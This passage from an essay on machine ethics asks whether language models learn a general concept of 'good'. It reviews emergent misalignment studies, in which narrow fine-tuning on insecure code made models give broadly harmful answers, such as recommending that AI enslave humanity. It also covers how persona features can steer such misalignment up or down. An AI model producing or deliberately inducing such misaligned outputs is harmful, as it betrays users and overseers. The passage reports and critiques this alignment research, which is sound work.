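Much larger studies have since found that people differ in judgements that matter for online moderation. For *D3CODE* (2024), Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues asked more than 4,000 people in 21 countries to rate about 4,500 sentences for offensiveness. The ratings differed substantially between regions, and people's moral values helped explain the differences. Everyone rated text in the same language, so translation can't explain them. But a study of isolated sentences can't show how much people would still disagree if they knew who was speaking and why.

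Some cultures may entirely lack a concept that others have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "chaste" has a role only within a certain kind of sexual morality, and industriousness seems to be a virtue only against a background such as the Protestant work ethic. A list of concepts made for one culture could therefore contain nothing close to a concept from another, even if the user adjusted the boundaries of the concepts on the list.

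Language models can track some of this variation, but the early ones did so poorly. In *Knowledge of Cultural Moral Norms in Large Language Models* (2023), Aida Ramezani and Yang Xu compared English language models with surveys of moral opinions in up to 55 countries on subjects such as divorce. The models predicted opinions across countries less accurately than they had predicted English speakers' norms in earlier work. Fine-tuning on the survey answers improved their predictions across countries but made them less accurate about English speakers' norms.

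Those models are now very old, and today's models probably know much more about other countries. The trade-off still illustrates the risk that a single entry for "wrong" in a list of concepts may hold one culture's version, or a blend of several that nobody holds. Separate entries for each group would avoid this. Even perfect predictions for all 55 countries would only show what people in each country think, and a user who wants to know which of them is right would need something else.

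### Is "good" a natural abstraction?

Wentworth distinguishes between human values and the things those values are about. He is confident that the things people care about, such as trees, friends and their own health, are natural abstractions. He later explained that the 70 per cent estimate in *Alignment By Default* was for this claim combined with the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, and that he had since raised it to at least 85 per cent. He is less certain that human values are a natural abstraction in their own right, mainly because values can differ so much between cultures.

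If Wentworth is right that the things we care about are natural abstractions, a capable model should have the concepts needed to describe almost any moral question. It may be able to identify a promise, who made it and who will suffer if it is broken. The chocolate and spinal tap examples show how much can remain unsettled even when a model can describe the question.

The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* considers what would follow if a model did have a concept of good. Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, led some people to believe that training can find a general and perhaps natural abstraction of good. If the abstraction is natural, other capable models should learn it too, and relying on it would be fairly safe. But the concept may be convergent only in what the post calls "some narrow basin", meaning that models learn it only under particular conditions. Then a model's concept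 of good could match ours in nearly every case we check and still differ under strong optimisation.

Rare errors in a model's concept matter more when a system optimises for that concept. Suppose that a model rates a million possible plans, and its ratings are sound for all but ten, which it rates highest although they would be disastrous. A person who checks plans at random will disagree with the model about only one in 100,000, so its concept of a good plan is right in almost every case. But a system that always carries out the highest-rated plan will choose a disastrous one every time. It selects the model's errors, much as an attacker finds images that a classifier gets wrong.

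The post leaves open which kind of abstraction Opus 3 has learned, and its readers disagreed. One guessed that "good" isn't natural in general but might be for a learner that mostly observes people. Another argued that human moral instincts are adaptations for intelligent primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, people in different cultures might arrive at the same concept of "good", but intelligent hive insects with a queen would not.

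A reply to this comment distinguished instincts from concepts. People are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic, yet they have the concepts of both. By the same reasoning, a model could have our concept of good without any inclination to be good.

### Evidence from narrow fine-tuning

An unexpected finding offers some evidence that models have a general concept of good and bad. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as intended, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including recommending that AI enslave humanity. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.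 On a broader set of 48 questions, 6 per cent were. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

Most of the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned a model on nearly identical flawed code presented as material for a security course. Something about the intention behind the code had apparently spread to other subjects. If a model represented insecure code and praise for dictators as unrelated, training on one should not bring out the other. A single concept that applies to both would explain the result.

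Researchers have since looked for that concept inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, uses a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after fine-tuning. The researchers found features for misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" feature, and could make misalignment more or less common by raising or lowering that feature's activity. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues did something similar with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Raising a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal.

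The same parts of a model also seem to contribute to misalignment after different kinds of harmful training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three fine-tuned versions of one of Alibaba's small Qwen models. The researchers ranked its attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their contribution to misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in every version. Because all three versions came from the same original model, this is evidence about how that model organises harmful behaviour and doesn't show that different models converge.

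The most detailed study looked for the concept before any harmful training took place. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same text twice, first with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and then with one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the words of the text were identical, any difference in the model's representation had to come from its idea of who was speaking. For each of four subjects, including code and sports, Nadaf reduced these differences to four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional representation. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the directions for two subjects, their overlap is

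$$\frac{1}{4}\lVert U^{\top} V \rVert_F^2 ,$$

which is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same region and averages 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for random directions. The average overlap was 0.513, more than 600 times the chance level.

Nadaf then tested whether these directions cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on harmful data made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed the directions from the model's activity throughout training, none of the answers were misaligned. Removing random directions instead made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without any harmful training, misaligned up to 45.4 per cent of its answers.

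The second result is more convincing. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have avoided broad misalignment because it learned very little from the harmful examples. Nadaf also tested only one model, and didn't reproduce in it the effect of presenting insecure code as teaching material. Misaligned answers were no rarer after training on the teaching version (4.5 to 8.0 per cent) than after training on the ordinary one (1.8 to 5.2 per cent).

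Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) doubt that emergent misalignment is as robust as it first seemed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little harmless training could quickly reverse the effect, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. The internal changes that earlier studies had linked to misalignment also didn't consistently accompany it.

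The misalignment is also less uniform than we might expect if training simply reversed one concept of good. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it was broad but uneven across questions. How the original model represented a question partly predicted how well aligned the answers to it would be after the harmful training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites an observation that different fine-tuned models can be misaligned in qualitatively different ways, and introduces a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately.

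Even if one internal direction explained most of the effect, it might not represent "bad". Nadaf's directions distinguish reckless speakers from cautious ones, and a cautious person can be cruel. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of the features they had found, they got stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Some of the features concerned sarcasm or deception. Perhaps the models have learned the concept of a villain, which agrees with "bad" in clear cases but would exclude a well-meaning person who does something terrible by mistake, and might include a sarcastic friend.

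The web documents also suggest that different models might share the concept because they learn from the same kinds of stories. This agreement, like much of the other agreement between language models, may come from human writing.

A misaligned model can still have the concept a human meant. Harmful answers on many unrelated subjects suggest that the model represents something close to harm and uses that representation to produce harm rather than avoid it. A probe or a sparse autoencoder might find a representation of "harmful" in such a model as easily as in a well-behaved one.

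These studies provide the least evidence about borderline cases, which cause most disputes over thick concepts. Nadaf, following the method of Betley and colleagues, used a second model to rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30. This method is sensible for detecting praise for dictators, but it leaves out most answers on which reasonable people would disagree. Nobody has tested whether the same internal directions can distinguish a cruel refusal to share chocolate with a child from a kind one.
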